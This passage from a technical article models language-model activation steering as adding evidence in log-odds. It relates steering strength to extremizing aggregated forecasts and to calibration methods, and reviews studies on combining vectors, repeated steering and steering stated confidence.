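|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 98.6% | 50 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 3.57 | 95.4% | 8.47 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 80.4% | 1.96 | 84.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 1 | 70% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor never reaches 2, however many forecasters join, because the errors they share don't cancel out.

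If the prior is not 50%, the factor should multiply only the evidence. At the magazine where 5% of reviews are favourable, suppose five readers each give a review a 20% chance of being favourable. Each reader then has 1.56 nats of evidence that it is. Multiplying that evidence by 1.67 gives 2.60 nats, which raises the probability from 5% to 41%. Multiplying the log-odds themselves by 1.67 would lower the probability from 20% to 9%, even though every reader has evidence that the review is favourable.

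### What studies of forecasters found

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why averages of many people's probabilities usually need to be made more extreme. One reason is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the right log-odds are 3 nats, or 95%, and two forecasters miss by 2 nats in opposite directions. Their probabilities are 99% and 73%, which average to 86%, while averaging their log-odds would give 95%. The other reason, as summarised in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021), is that each forecaster is missing information. Each should give a less extreme probability because others may know something useful, and a plain average keeps that caution even after everyone's information has been combined.

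The size of the correction is harder to settle. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a 2014 study by Satopää and colleagues in which extremizing gave the best results on a collection of geopolitical questions. The post still gives reasons for scepticism, partly because someone has to choose the extremizing factor. The factor that would have worked best on past questions may be wrong for future ones.

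*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) derives the factor from what the forecasters know. In its partial-information framework, forecasts differ because each forecaster sees a different part of the available information. Suppose two forecasters see four clues each, they share two of the clues, and every clue is worth 0.5 nats. Each forecaster has 2 nats of evidence, but together they have only six different clues, so the total is 3 nats, not 4.

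Someone who sees only the two forecasts can't tell how much of each came from the shared clues. If the strength of the clues varies as in the Gaussian model, the two forecasters' signals have a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1.33, and the best estimate is 2.67 nats. The paper therefore distinguishes an ideal "oracular" forecast from a "revealed" one, which is the best anyone can do in practice. On real forecasts of one-time events, the revealed method did better than other methods based on a statistical model.

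The framework also explains why some groups' forecasts need less extremizing. Teams of superforecasters, people selected for their records in forecasting tournaments, often needed little or none, and people who rated their own expertise highly needed less than others. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes the same pattern for teams that work closely together, whose members come to share most of what they know. Forecasts from widely different sources need a lot of extremizing.

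Neyman and Roughgarden ask how accurate a combined forecast someone can guarantee without knowing how much the experts' evidence overlaps. They study forecasts of any quantity, such as economic growth, and measure squared error. In their example, a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and two experts each see a different toss. If both see heads, each estimates the chance at 2/3, but two heads together justify 3/4. The combined forecast should therefore be 1.5 times as far from the prior of 1/2 as the experts' average is.

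For some kinds of information, every method fails. Suppose two experts each see one of two independent fair coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Both experts say 50%, although together they know the answer. Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases by assuming, roughly, that a new signal is worth less the more signals you already have. They then calculate how much of the possible improvement over the prior each method is guaranteed to achieve.

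| Number of experts | One expert chosen at random | Plain average | Average moved away from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The factor used for the last column depends only on the number of experts and approaches $\sqrt3$, about 1.73, as that number grows. These are worst-case guarantees, so typical results may be much better. But no fixed factor can guarantee more than $4k/(k+1)^2$ for $k$ experts, which is 56% for five, because it can't suit both identical signals, where any extremizing is a mistake, and independent ones, where a lot of it is right.

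Sometimes the average should even move towards the prior. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) examines when this "anti-extremizing" is appropriate. It is clearly appropriate when the forecasters are overconfident, but it can also be right when they are not. Suppose that, for a review at the magazine, one reader gives a probability of 1% and another gives 30%, using independent evidence. The average is 15.5%. Relative to the 5% prior, the readers have −1.65 and +2.10 nats of evidence, which add up to 0.45 nats and give a probability of 7.6%. The average is too high because it gives too little weight to the reader who gave 1%.

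### Steering strength as an extremizing factor

None of these papers is about activations, so applying them to steering is an inference. It assumes that vectors add a fixed number of nats, in which case the steering strength $m$ has the same role as the extremizing factor.

A difference-of-means vector averages the evidence in its texts, so a vector made from 1,000 reviews carries no more nats of evidence than one made from 50 similar reviews. Averaging makes sense if the reviews are by other critics about other films, because they are examples of favourable reviews rather than separate clues about the present one. If the texts are instead five notes by the present critic about the present film, their evidence should add up. With a correlation of 0.5 between the notes, the right strength is 1.67 rather than 1, assuming the subtracted texts are neutral.

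The limit on fixed factors also applies to steering, because the same strength can't be right both for a prompt that already contains the vector's evidence and for one that contains none of it.

### A prompt that already states the concept

Suppose a vector carries 2 nats of evidence that a critic is pleased, and the prompt has already supplied 1 of those nats. After reading the prompt, the model gives "pleased" a probability of 20%. Adding the full vector raises this to 65%, but only 1 nat is new, so the correct probability is 40%. The error is largest when the prompt states the concept outright. If the prompt has supplied both nats, the probability should stay at 20%, but steering still raises it to 65%.

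Bigelow and colleagues' belief-dynamics equation implies this error, because it gives steering the same effect in nats no matter how many examples of the persona the prompt already contains.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, compared steering with and without a written instruction in the prompt. They built vectors from pairs of prompts that differed only in an instruction, such as a request to answer in lowercase or in JSON. Without the written instruction, steering raised the share of correctly formatted answers in four small models from about 10% to about 30%, a rise of 1.35 nats in log-odds. With the instruction, the unsteered models already formatted 60% to 90% of answers correctly. Another 1.35 nats would raise 60% to 85% and 90% to 97%, but steering noticeably improved only two of the four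 models, and the improvement was statistically significant in only one.

At first sight, this suggests that the models discounted repeated evidence. But Stolfo and colleagues had built a discount into their method. For format instructions they don't add a fixed amount. They measure how far the activation $h$ already extends along the unit vector $u$ for the instruction, and add only what is missing:

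$$h' = h+(\bar z-h\cdot u)\,u$$

The target $\bar z$ is the average of $h\cdot u$ over prompts that contain the instruction. If the target is 10, an activation at 4 moves by 6 and one at 9 moves by 1. In the earlier example, a rule like this would add the missing nat and give 40%. The rule is correct only if the prompt and the vector carry the same evidence. If the prompt's 1 nat had come from an unrelated clue, the total should be 3 nats, but the rule would stop at 2.

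In their experiment on length, they asked the Phi-3 model to answer 200 prompts with limits of one to five sentences, and added a vector for brevity at a constant strength. The model kept to the limit significantly more often for all five limits, so a vector can still help after the prompt has stated the aim. This doesn't refute double counting, because a user who asks for three sentences wants the model to comply every time, so the vector can't make compliance too likely. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, likewise found that combining prompting and steering gave the best balance between control and quality in summaries, which is also a test of usefulness.

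A model's default behaviour can also supply the evidence that a vector would add. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) had a language model score how strongly steered answers expressed each of 53 traits, from 0 to 100. Nine traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were already strong without steering. Steering raised their scores by an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3-8B and 2.4 in gpt-oss-20b. The average gains were 21.4 and 11.3 points for 19 general traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, most of which Qwen hardly showed by default.

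Discounting of repeated evidence could explain the small gains, but so could the S-shaped curve of probability against evidence, which is nearly flat where a trait is already strong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how many nats the vector adds on two sets of prompts that give a concept the same probability, one by stating it and the other through unrelated clues. The additive rule predicts the same shift for both sets, whereas a model that discounts repeated evidence would shift less on the prompts that state the concept. None of these studies makes that comparison.

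### Several vectors at once

In the Gaussian case, each vector $v_i$ adds $D^2$ nats to its own concept. It also adds $\kappa D^2$ nats to each of the other concepts, where $\kappa$ is the cosine between their vectors, measured after rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. If all $n$ vectors have the same length and the same cosine with one another, their sum gives every concept

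$$D^2\,\big(1+(n-1)\kappa\big)$$

nats. The expression in brackets is the denominator of the extremizing factor, with $\kappa$ in place of $\rho$. This is no coincidence, because $\kappa$ is also the correlation between the readings of the concepts' linear probes. Dividing the sum by it gives each concept its intended dose. Here are the doses for five vectors that are worth 2 nats each on their own.

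| Cosine $\kappa$ | Sum of the vectors | Average of the vectors | Sum divided by $1+4\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.2 nats | 0.24 nats | 2 nats |
| 0 | 2 nats | 0.4 nats | 2 nats |
| 0.5 | 6 nats | 1.2 nats | 2 nats |
| 1 | 10 nats | 2 nats | 2 nats |

Adding related vectors therefore overshoots, while averaging unrelated ones makes the combined effect too weak. Vectors that point partly away from one another partly cancel. *ORBIT* (2026) points out that a strongly opposed pair becomes more likely as the number of traits grows. Five vectors form 10 pairs, and 13 form 78.

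Early results on combining steering vectors were discouraging. Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024), in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, made vectors for five behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, including agreeableness, wealth-seeking, anti-immigration views and myopia (a preference for immediate rewards). They summed or averaged the five vectors, with or without individual weights, and added the result at one layer. The effects were mostly smaller than with single vectors, and only myopia changed substantially in the intended direction. Anti-immigration views generally moved in the opposite direction.

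Dilution would explain why averaged vectors had weak effects, but not why summed vectors had weak or reversed effects, unless some of the vectors opposed one another. Adding the weighted sum and subtracting it both increased myopia, but the weights differed between the two directions, so this doesn't clearly violate the additive rule. When van der Weij and colleagues instead added the vectors at five neighbouring layers, myopia and wealth-seeking responded about as well as they had to single vectors, while agreeableness and anti-immigration views were less stable. The sycophancy vector didn't work even by itself.

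In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested the role of the angle more directly. They steered two Llama and two Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, towards both another language and shorter answers, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best alone. This generally worked. For example, when asked in English how vaccinations protect people, a steered Llama gave a very short answer in German. The combination became less reliable in later layers, where the cosine between the two vectors was higher. This fits the prediction that related vectors interfere, but they measured success rates rather than nats, so the result doesn't show that the interference was an overdose.

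Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, compared several ways of adding two vectors for writing style, such as rhetorical questions and an informal tone. A language model scored how clearly each style came through and how coherent the text was, both from 0 to 100. Subbiah and colleagues counted a coherence score below 75 as a failure.

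| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B: loss of style | Qwen 2.5 7B: coherence | Llama 3.1 8B: loss of style | Llama 3.1 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each vector at its own layer | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Sum after removing the overlap | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Average of vectors at their best single strengths | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
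| Average of equal-length vectors, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The last two methods show dilution. Subbiah and colleagues kept the overall strength at twice the typical length of a vector as they added more vectors, so each style got a dose of about 1 with two vectors and about 0.5 with four. As the additive account predicts, the styles faded while the text became more coherent. Subbiah and colleagues conclude that the strength probably has to rise with the number of vectors.

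Overlap does not explain the other losses. When both vectors belong at the same layer, the second method subtracts from one vector its component along the other. If the vectors have a cosine of 0.5 and each provides 2 nats of evidence for its style, the two styles should then get 2 and 2.5 nats, close to what was intended. Yet the styles became much weaker and the text was often incoherent. The total size of the change is a likelier cause. Each vector already had the strength that worked best alone, and the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1.41 times as long as either.

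The vectors' total size could also explain the failures in the largest set of combinations. Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B with all 171 pairs of their 19 general traits, setting both vectors to the highest strength from their single-vector tests. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one crowded out the other in 67, and both fell by more than 20 points in 40. All 40 failures were among the 120 pairs in which the model showed neither trait strongly by default. A trait that the model already shows strongly doesn't depend on its vector, which may be why no pair containing one collapsed. A repeat at lower strengths would show whether the failures come from the particular combinations or from pushing the activations too far. Deng (2026) also reports in *GEMS* that models collapse when several directions are added without constraints, and attributes the collapse to two independent causes.

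These experiments combine vectors for different traits. The worst double counting should come from combining several vectors for the same trait, such as sentiment vectors made from reviews of films, restaurants and hotels. Summing five such vectors with a pairwise cosine of 0.5 should produce three times the intended shift in sentiment. These studies don't test that prediction or the correction of dividing by $1+(n-1)\kappa$.

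### The same vector at every token

Stolfo and colleagues add their vector at every token because models tend to drift from instructions as they write. But each steered token also becomes context for later ones. A model steered towards favourable reviews writes warm sentences, which are evidence of a pleased critic, and the vector is then added on top of that evidence.

This feedback need not raise the model's average belief. Suppose the model gives "pleased" a probability of 20%, and we add a vector worth 2 nats. If the vector acts as a changed prior, the shift stays at 2 nats and the model starts writing with a belief of 65%. If it then samples each sentence according to its current belief and updates by Bayes' rule, its average belief over many texts stays at 65% by the martingale property, although its belief in any one text drifts towards 0 or 1. In the end, about 65% of the reviews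 are firmly favourable and 35% firmly unfavourable.

The balance fails if the vector counts as new evidence in every sentence. At 2 nats per sentence, five sentences add 10 nats and raise the belief to 99.98%, even before the model updates on its own words. The balance can also fail if the program always picks the most probable word instead of drawing one at random. The text is then more one-sided than the model's belief, and the model may update on it as though a pleased critic had written it.

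In Li and colleagues' coin-toss experiments, the shift grew in some models but not in others. The researchers supplied the tosses, so the experiments don't show what happens when the steered model writes its own evidence.

Steering only the prompt avoids repeated addition. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) train vectors for this purpose in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. A plain difference of means may not be enough, since a single addition faded quickly in two of the models that Li and colleagues tested. Another option is the rule that Stolfo and colleagues use for format instructions, which adds only what is missing at each token. If the text so far has already moved the activation towards the target, the next addition is smaller.

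The model's own text can also be evidence against the vector. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering every generated token towards an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from sparse autoencoders and set the strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was asked to explain probability and began by discussing standing, sitting and lying positions. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again, and its score rose from 0 to 75 even though the steering continued.

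Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered answers and improved in 3.8%, while the four smaller models improved in less than 1%. None of the 7,892 answers without steering contained a restart. These figures count only explicit restarts, not answers that drift back to the topic without comment. Instructing Llama 3.3 70B to stop and return to the question after going off topic raised its restarts to 31.7% and its successful recoveries to 14.8%.

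To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, against 2–3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts succeeded, against about 50% of the steered model's. So the text alone can trigger a restart, and continued steering makes restarts rarer and less successful. In the additive account, the mismatch between question and answer is evidence against the steered topic, while the vector keeps adding evidence for that topic.

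They also measured how much relevant text helps a model that is still being steered. They took 447 answers in which the model had recovered and scored the continuations for relevance. The average was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a relevant opening written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant context therefore offsets part of the vector's effect. The gap between 30.4 and 54.5 may mean that correcting itself helps the model resist steering, but selection probably contributes, since the sample included only answers whose corrections had worked.

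These vectors had nothing to do with the questions, so the context counteracted them. In ordinary steering towards a mood or a persona, the steered text supports the vector, so double counting should appear there. Researchers could test for it by stopping a steered model after each sentence and measuring its log-odds for the concept with the vector on and off. If the difference grows, the model is counting the same evidence again with every sentence.

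## When a steered model is calibrated

A steering vector can add exactly the intended number of nats of evidence, without double-counting any, and still leave the model with wrong probabilities. Whether the steered model counts as calibrated depends partly on the definition, because researchers use "calibrated" for three different properties.

One requirement for calibration is that steering changes the model's probabilities by the right amount. By Bayes' rule, a vector that stands for 2 nats of evidence should raise a probability of 20% to about 65%. Bigelow and colleagues test this, but they fit the number of nats to the model's answers. A vector therefore fails their test only if its shift in log-odds varies. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) notes that steering effects vary a lot.

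Another property is calibration in the earlier sense, meaning that probabilities match outcomes. Finally, a model's stated confidence can match its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it says it is 80% sure of are right. A model can have one of these properties without the others. Adding 3 nats to every review at the magazine changed the probabilities as Bayes' rule prescribes, but they no longer matched the outcomes. Stated confidence is text that the model writes about its own answers, so it can be inaccurate even when the model's probabilities for critics' opinions are good.

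### Intercept and slope

Statisticians often repair a miscalibrated probability $p$ by fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale, a method called logistic recalibration:

$$\operatorname{logit} q=\alpha+\beta\,\operatorname{logit} p$$

Here $\operatorname{logit} p$ is the log-odds of $p$, and $q$ is the corrected probability. The intercept $\alpha$ is in nats and is unrelated to the exponent in the belief-dynamics equation. For a model that is already calibrated, $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$.

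A constant vector that adds $s$ nats to the log-odds sets the intercept $\alpha$ to $s$ and leaves the slope $\beta$ at 1. Extremizing, which makes up for evidence that an average leaves out, raises $\beta$ above 1. If the prior isn't 50%, extremizing only the evidence also changes $\alpha$ to $(1-\beta)$ times the prior log-odds.

| Original probability | Add 1 nat ($\alpha=1$) | Extremize ($\beta=1.5$) | Reverse of extremizing ($\beta=0.5$) |
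|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 4% | 25% |
| 50% | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 86% | 78% | 60% |

If the model was calibrated before steering, the events that it now gives 23%, 73% and 86% still happen 10%, 50% and 70% of the time. When the three cases are equally common, the average gap, called the expected calibration error (ECE), is 17.6 percentage points. To compute the ECE on real data, researchers group predictions of similar size, compare each group's mean probability with the observed frequency, and average the gaps.

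The log loss (minus the log-probability of the actual outcome) also rises. For an event with true probability $p$, an unwarranted shift of $s$ nats costs on average

$$\ln\!\big(1-p+p\,e^{s}\big)-p\,s\;\approx\;\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,s^2$$

nats, or about 0.09 nats in this example. For small shifts, doubling the dose roughly quadruples the cost.

A constant vector also can't correct a model that is overconfident in both directions. Suppose the model gives 95% to events that happen 80% of the time and 5% to events that happen 20% of the time. Adding a constant to the log-odds improves the low probabilities but worsens the high ones, and subtracting one does the opposite. Multiplying the log-odds by 0.47 corrects both.

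### Correcting a wrong base rate

Constant steering is exactly right when a model's prior odds are wrong by a fixed factor. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) studies this problem in classifiers. In its example, a medical study recruits equal numbers of people with and without a disease, so a classifier trained on them learns a base rate of 50%, which is far too high for the general population.

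If people with the disease look the same in the study as outside it, and so do people without it, each patient's log-likelihood ratio stays the same. Only the prior changes, so

$$\operatorname{logit} q=\operatorname{logit} p+\big(\operatorname{logit}\pi_{\text{new}}-\operatorname{logit}\pi_{\text{old}}\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. The bracket doesn't depend on the patient. If 2% of the population has the disease, it equals −3.89 nats, and a patient whom the classifier gave 90% has a probability of only about 16%.

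The same arithmetic justified adding 3 nats after the magazine hired a kinder editor. If the new editor also told critics to hide their opinions, each review would contain less evidence. The slope would then also have to fall, and a constant vector couldn't lower it.

Often nobody knows the new base rate. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled cases by repeating two steps. They correct every probability using the current estimate, then average the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate. They tested this on artificial data with a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When only 10% of the new cases belonged to the first class, the method estimated 14.7%. Correcting with that estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate.

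In principle, the same procedure could set a steering strength without labels. A researcher would steer the model, average its probabilities over many unlabelled reviews, convert the average into a new shift and repeat. The procedure adjusts only the prior, so it relies on the model to weigh the evidence in each review correctly.

### Changing the slope

To change the slope, the strength has to depend on the activation. Let a linear probe give the concept's log-odds as $\ell=w\cdot h+k$, and let $v$ be the steering vector. The replacement

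$$h'=h+\frac{(\beta-1)\,\ell}{w\cdot v}\,v$$

changes the log-odds from $\ell$ to $\beta\ell$. In effect, it stretches or shrinks the activation along the concept's direction, measured from the point where the probe reads 50%.

The earlier probe, which has weights (1.5, −0.2) and a constant of −3, gives the activation (1.5, 4) log-odds of −1.55. To double them, we add the vector (2, 0) at a strength of −0.52. For the activation (4, 4), whose log-odds are +2.2, the right strength is +0.73. Adding the vector at the same strength to both activations would have moved them in the same direction.

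The rule that Stolfo and colleagues use for format instructions is an extreme case because it moves every activation to the same target. If the probe points along the steering direction, the slope is 0 and the prompt's own evidence disappears. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, train a probe to predict the model's error and change an activation only if the predicted error is above a threshold. They then make the smallest change that brings the prediction down to the threshold. The probe's reading therefore has a slope of 1 below the threshold and 0 above it.

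They also describe their method as calibrating the steering, but by this they mean choosing the threshold on held-out data. They steer only if some threshold improves accuracy by more than a statistical margin, which depends on the number $K$ of thresholds they try and the number $N$ of held-out examples:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N}}$$

With ten thresholds, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.01$ (the value they use), accuracy has to rise by at least 6.2 percentage points. This requirement protects against steering that lowers accuracy, but it doesn't check whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

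### Fitting the strength on held-out data

If calibration is the goal, log loss is a better criterion than accuracy or expected calibration error (ECE). Accuracy changes only when a probability crosses 50%, and a model can reach an ECE of zero by assigning the base rate to every case. Expected log loss is lowest when each probability is correct given the information available to the model.

Suppose we have held-out reviews whose verdicts we know, with $y_i=1$ for a favourable one and 0 otherwise, and the unsteered model gives them log-odds $\ell_i$. If $\sigma$ converts log-odds into probabilities, the log loss of a constant shift $s$ has a single minimum, where

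$$\sum_i\sigma(\ell_i+s)=\sum_i y_i$$

The best shift therefore makes the average probability equal the observed frequency. If the model gives each of 1,000 reviews a 5% chance of being favourable, the best shift is zero when 50 are favourable and about 3 nats when 510 are. The steering strength is this shift divided by $a$, the number of nats the vector adds per unit of strength.

This division assumes that the vector is exactly additive, so it is safer to run the steered model at several strengths and compare the log losses directly. Fitting $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the steered probabilities then shows what error remains. If the best $\beta$ is far from 1, a constant shift can't fix the remaining error.

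### Mixing steered and unsteered outputs

One could use the steered model half the time and the unsteered model the other half, instead of reducing the vector's strength. Over many answers, this is linear pooling of the two models. *Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that a weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

The reason takes a few lines. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be calibrated forecasts. Among the cases with a given $p_1$, the event happens with exactly that frequency, so the expected value $E[y\,p_1]$ equals $E[p_1^2]$, and likewise for $p_2$. For the average $P=\lambda p_1+(1-\lambda)p_2$, it follows that

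$$E[yP]-E[P^2]=\lambda(1-\lambda)\,E\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big]$$

If $P$ were calibrated, the left side would be zero, but the right side is positive unless the forecasts always agree. The positive sign means $P$ stays too close to the base rate.

For example, suppose one forecaster always gives 50%, and another has more information and gives 90% or 10%. If both are calibrated, the event happens 90% or 10% of the time, but their average forecast is 70% or 30%. A slope of 2.6 on the log odds would correct this. Ranjan and Gneiting instead pass the average through the cumulative curve of a beta distribution, which has two adjustable parameters. Setting both to 5 moves 70% to 90% and 30% to 10%. According to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), the same transformation can recalibrate a single forecast.

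The theorem doesn't apply directly to a constant vector, because the steered and unsteered models can't both be calibrated. Steering raises every probability, so at most one model's average probability can equal the observed frequency. Mixing the two models' probabilities is still a poor substitute for using a weaker vector. Suppose the correct shift is 1 nat and the available vector adds 2. Steering at half strength correctly turns 10%, 50% and 70% into 23%, 73% and 86%, but an equal mixture gives 28%, 69% and 82%.

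The theorem does apply if the steered and unsteered outputs are recalibrated separately and then averaged. Where the two disagree, the average will need a slope above 1. But if both are overconfident, averaging may improve calibration. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes work by Hora showing that a linear pool of overconfident forecasts can be better calibrated than the individual forecasts.

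### Measurements of truthfulness steering

Few studies of steering measure calibration. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma 2 models. Its 15 measures include fluency, mathematics, social bias and safety, but not ECE, log loss or the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between a probability and the outcome.

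Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, do report all three for truthfulness steering on multiple-choice questions. The steering method, Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), changes the outputs of selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. On the reading test RACE, it left accuracy almost unchanged but raised the ECE from 3.2 to 12.0 percentage points in Mistral 7B and from 4.4 to 16.6 in DeepSeek 7B. Log loss rose by 19% in both models, although the Brier score fell by 10%.

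These results would fit the intercept argument well, since the unsteered models were nearly calibrated on RACE. But the figures are strangely regular, especially the ECEs on three other tests.

| Test | Mistral 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepSeek 7B | ECE after ÷ before, every model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 8.58 → 26.01 | 4.84 → 14.67 | 6.20 → 18.80 | 3.03 |
| HellaSwag | 32.88 → 12.18 | 28.51 → 10.56 | 29.48 → 10.92 | 0.37 |
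| Math-MC | 20.16 → 75.94 | 5.12 → 19.29 | 13.11 → 49.39 | 3.77 |

Separate measurements of three models would be unlikely to show such exactly proportional responses, so the ITI figures are weak evidence about how truthfulness steering affects calibration.

Miao and colleagues also propose CORAL, which they call a steering method, although it corrects the output probabilities instead of the activations. A small network reads the activations for each answer option and predicts the difference between the option's probability and its target, which is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong. CORAL then adds the predicted difference to the probability. On the knowledge test MMLU, this reduced Mistral's ECE from 18.5 to 3.3 points. The correction differs from question to question, so the result doesn't show what a constant vector can do.

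### Measurements of stated confidence

The best evidence on constant vectors concerns stated confidence. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found that a single direction controls how uncertain a model sounds, which correlates only moderately with how uncertain it is. Steering along this direction reduced confident false answers to short questions by about 30%, but this doesn't show whether the model's remaining confidence matched its accuracy.

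Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) measured that match in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They had small Qwen and Llama models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99. To build a vector, they replaced confidently wrong answers in the prompt with the correct ones and recorded how ten of the model's components changed. They used the cases in which the replacement sharply lowered the stated confidence. They then subtracted the same multiple of this vector on every question when the model rated its confidence.

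The vector doesn't seem to represent knowledge of the truth. In Qwen, replacing the model's answer with another wrong answer or an unrelated phrase lowered confidence almost as much as replacing it with the correct answer. The models were apparently confident in whatever answer they had given.

Subtracting the vector still greatly improved the calibration of Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions.

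| Strength subtracted | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

The ECE is lowest at a strength of 0.6, but the Brier score is lowest at 0.5. A model that is right 20% of the time and states 20% confidence on every question would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. So at 0.6, Llama may have been stating nearly the same low confidence on every question. In the larger Qwen 2.5 7B, the same method reduced the ECE on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068.

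Zhao and colleagues also compared steering with standard corrections to the stated numbers. Temperature scaling changes only the slope, while Platt scaling fits both the slope and the intercept.

| Model and questions | ECE before | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Best steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.568 | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, NQOpen | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.036 | 0.088 |
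| Qwen 2.5 3B, NQOpen | 0.555 | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.103 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 0.176 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.074 |

The intercept argument predicts this pattern. If a model states 80% and is right 20% of the time, reducing the slope can lower its confidence only to 50%, which leaves a gap of 0.30. A shift of −2.8 nats removes the gap. Steering therefore does much better than changing the slope in the first three rows. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, changing the slope is enough, and steering does worse.

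Platt scaling beat steering in all four comparisons, even though steering had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues picked its best strength on the full data but tested the standard corrections on held-out questions. For someone who has labelled answers and only wants accurate confidence figures, correcting the figures afterwards is simpler and works better.

A constant vector also carries no information about which answers deserve less confidence. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found separate directions in Qwen 2.5 7B for stated confidence and for the actual chance of a correct answer. The directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04. Moving along the confidence direction therefore changes how sure the model sounds but gives almost no information about whether it is right.

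They conclude that no single strength suits every question, so they choose one for each. A probe first estimates the chance of a correct answer from the activation at the end of the prompt. They then look up which strength produced that level of stated confidence on validation questions, and apply it while the model rates its confidence. The model solves the problem in a separate run, because steering its confidence during solving reduced its accuracy.

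On competition mathematics problems, steering models to state a probe's estimate of correctness reduced the expected calibration error from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. All the information about correctness comes from the probe, however, and the published comparison doesn't include the simpler option of showing users the probe's estimate directly.

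### An experiment on outcomes

None of these studies steers a model's belief in a concept such as sentiment and checks the resulting probabilities against known outcomes at different base rates. Film reviews with star ratings would suit such an experiment. Researchers could show a model only the first sentence of each review, ask whether the critic liked the film, and record the probability of "Yes". They could draw four test sets from the same pool of reviews, with favourable shares of 5%, 20%, 50% and 80%. This would change the base rate but not how pleased and displeased critics write.

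They would then run each set at many steering strengths, fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on half of the reviews and measure log loss on the other half. If steering is additive, the fitted slope should be the same at every strength. The shift that minimises log loss should also be 1.56 nats larger for the 20% set than for the 5% set, which is the difference between the two base rates in log-odds. If the slope changed with strength, the vector would also be altering how much weight the model gives to the review, as seemed to happen when Li and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B on coin tosses.

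## Whether the shift is the same for every input

The additive rule predicts that a steering vector shifts every input by the same amount. To test this, researchers have to measure the shift on each input separately, because a vector that adds 4 nats on some prompts and nothing on others can have the right average effect and still give wrong probabilities.

### One slope per question

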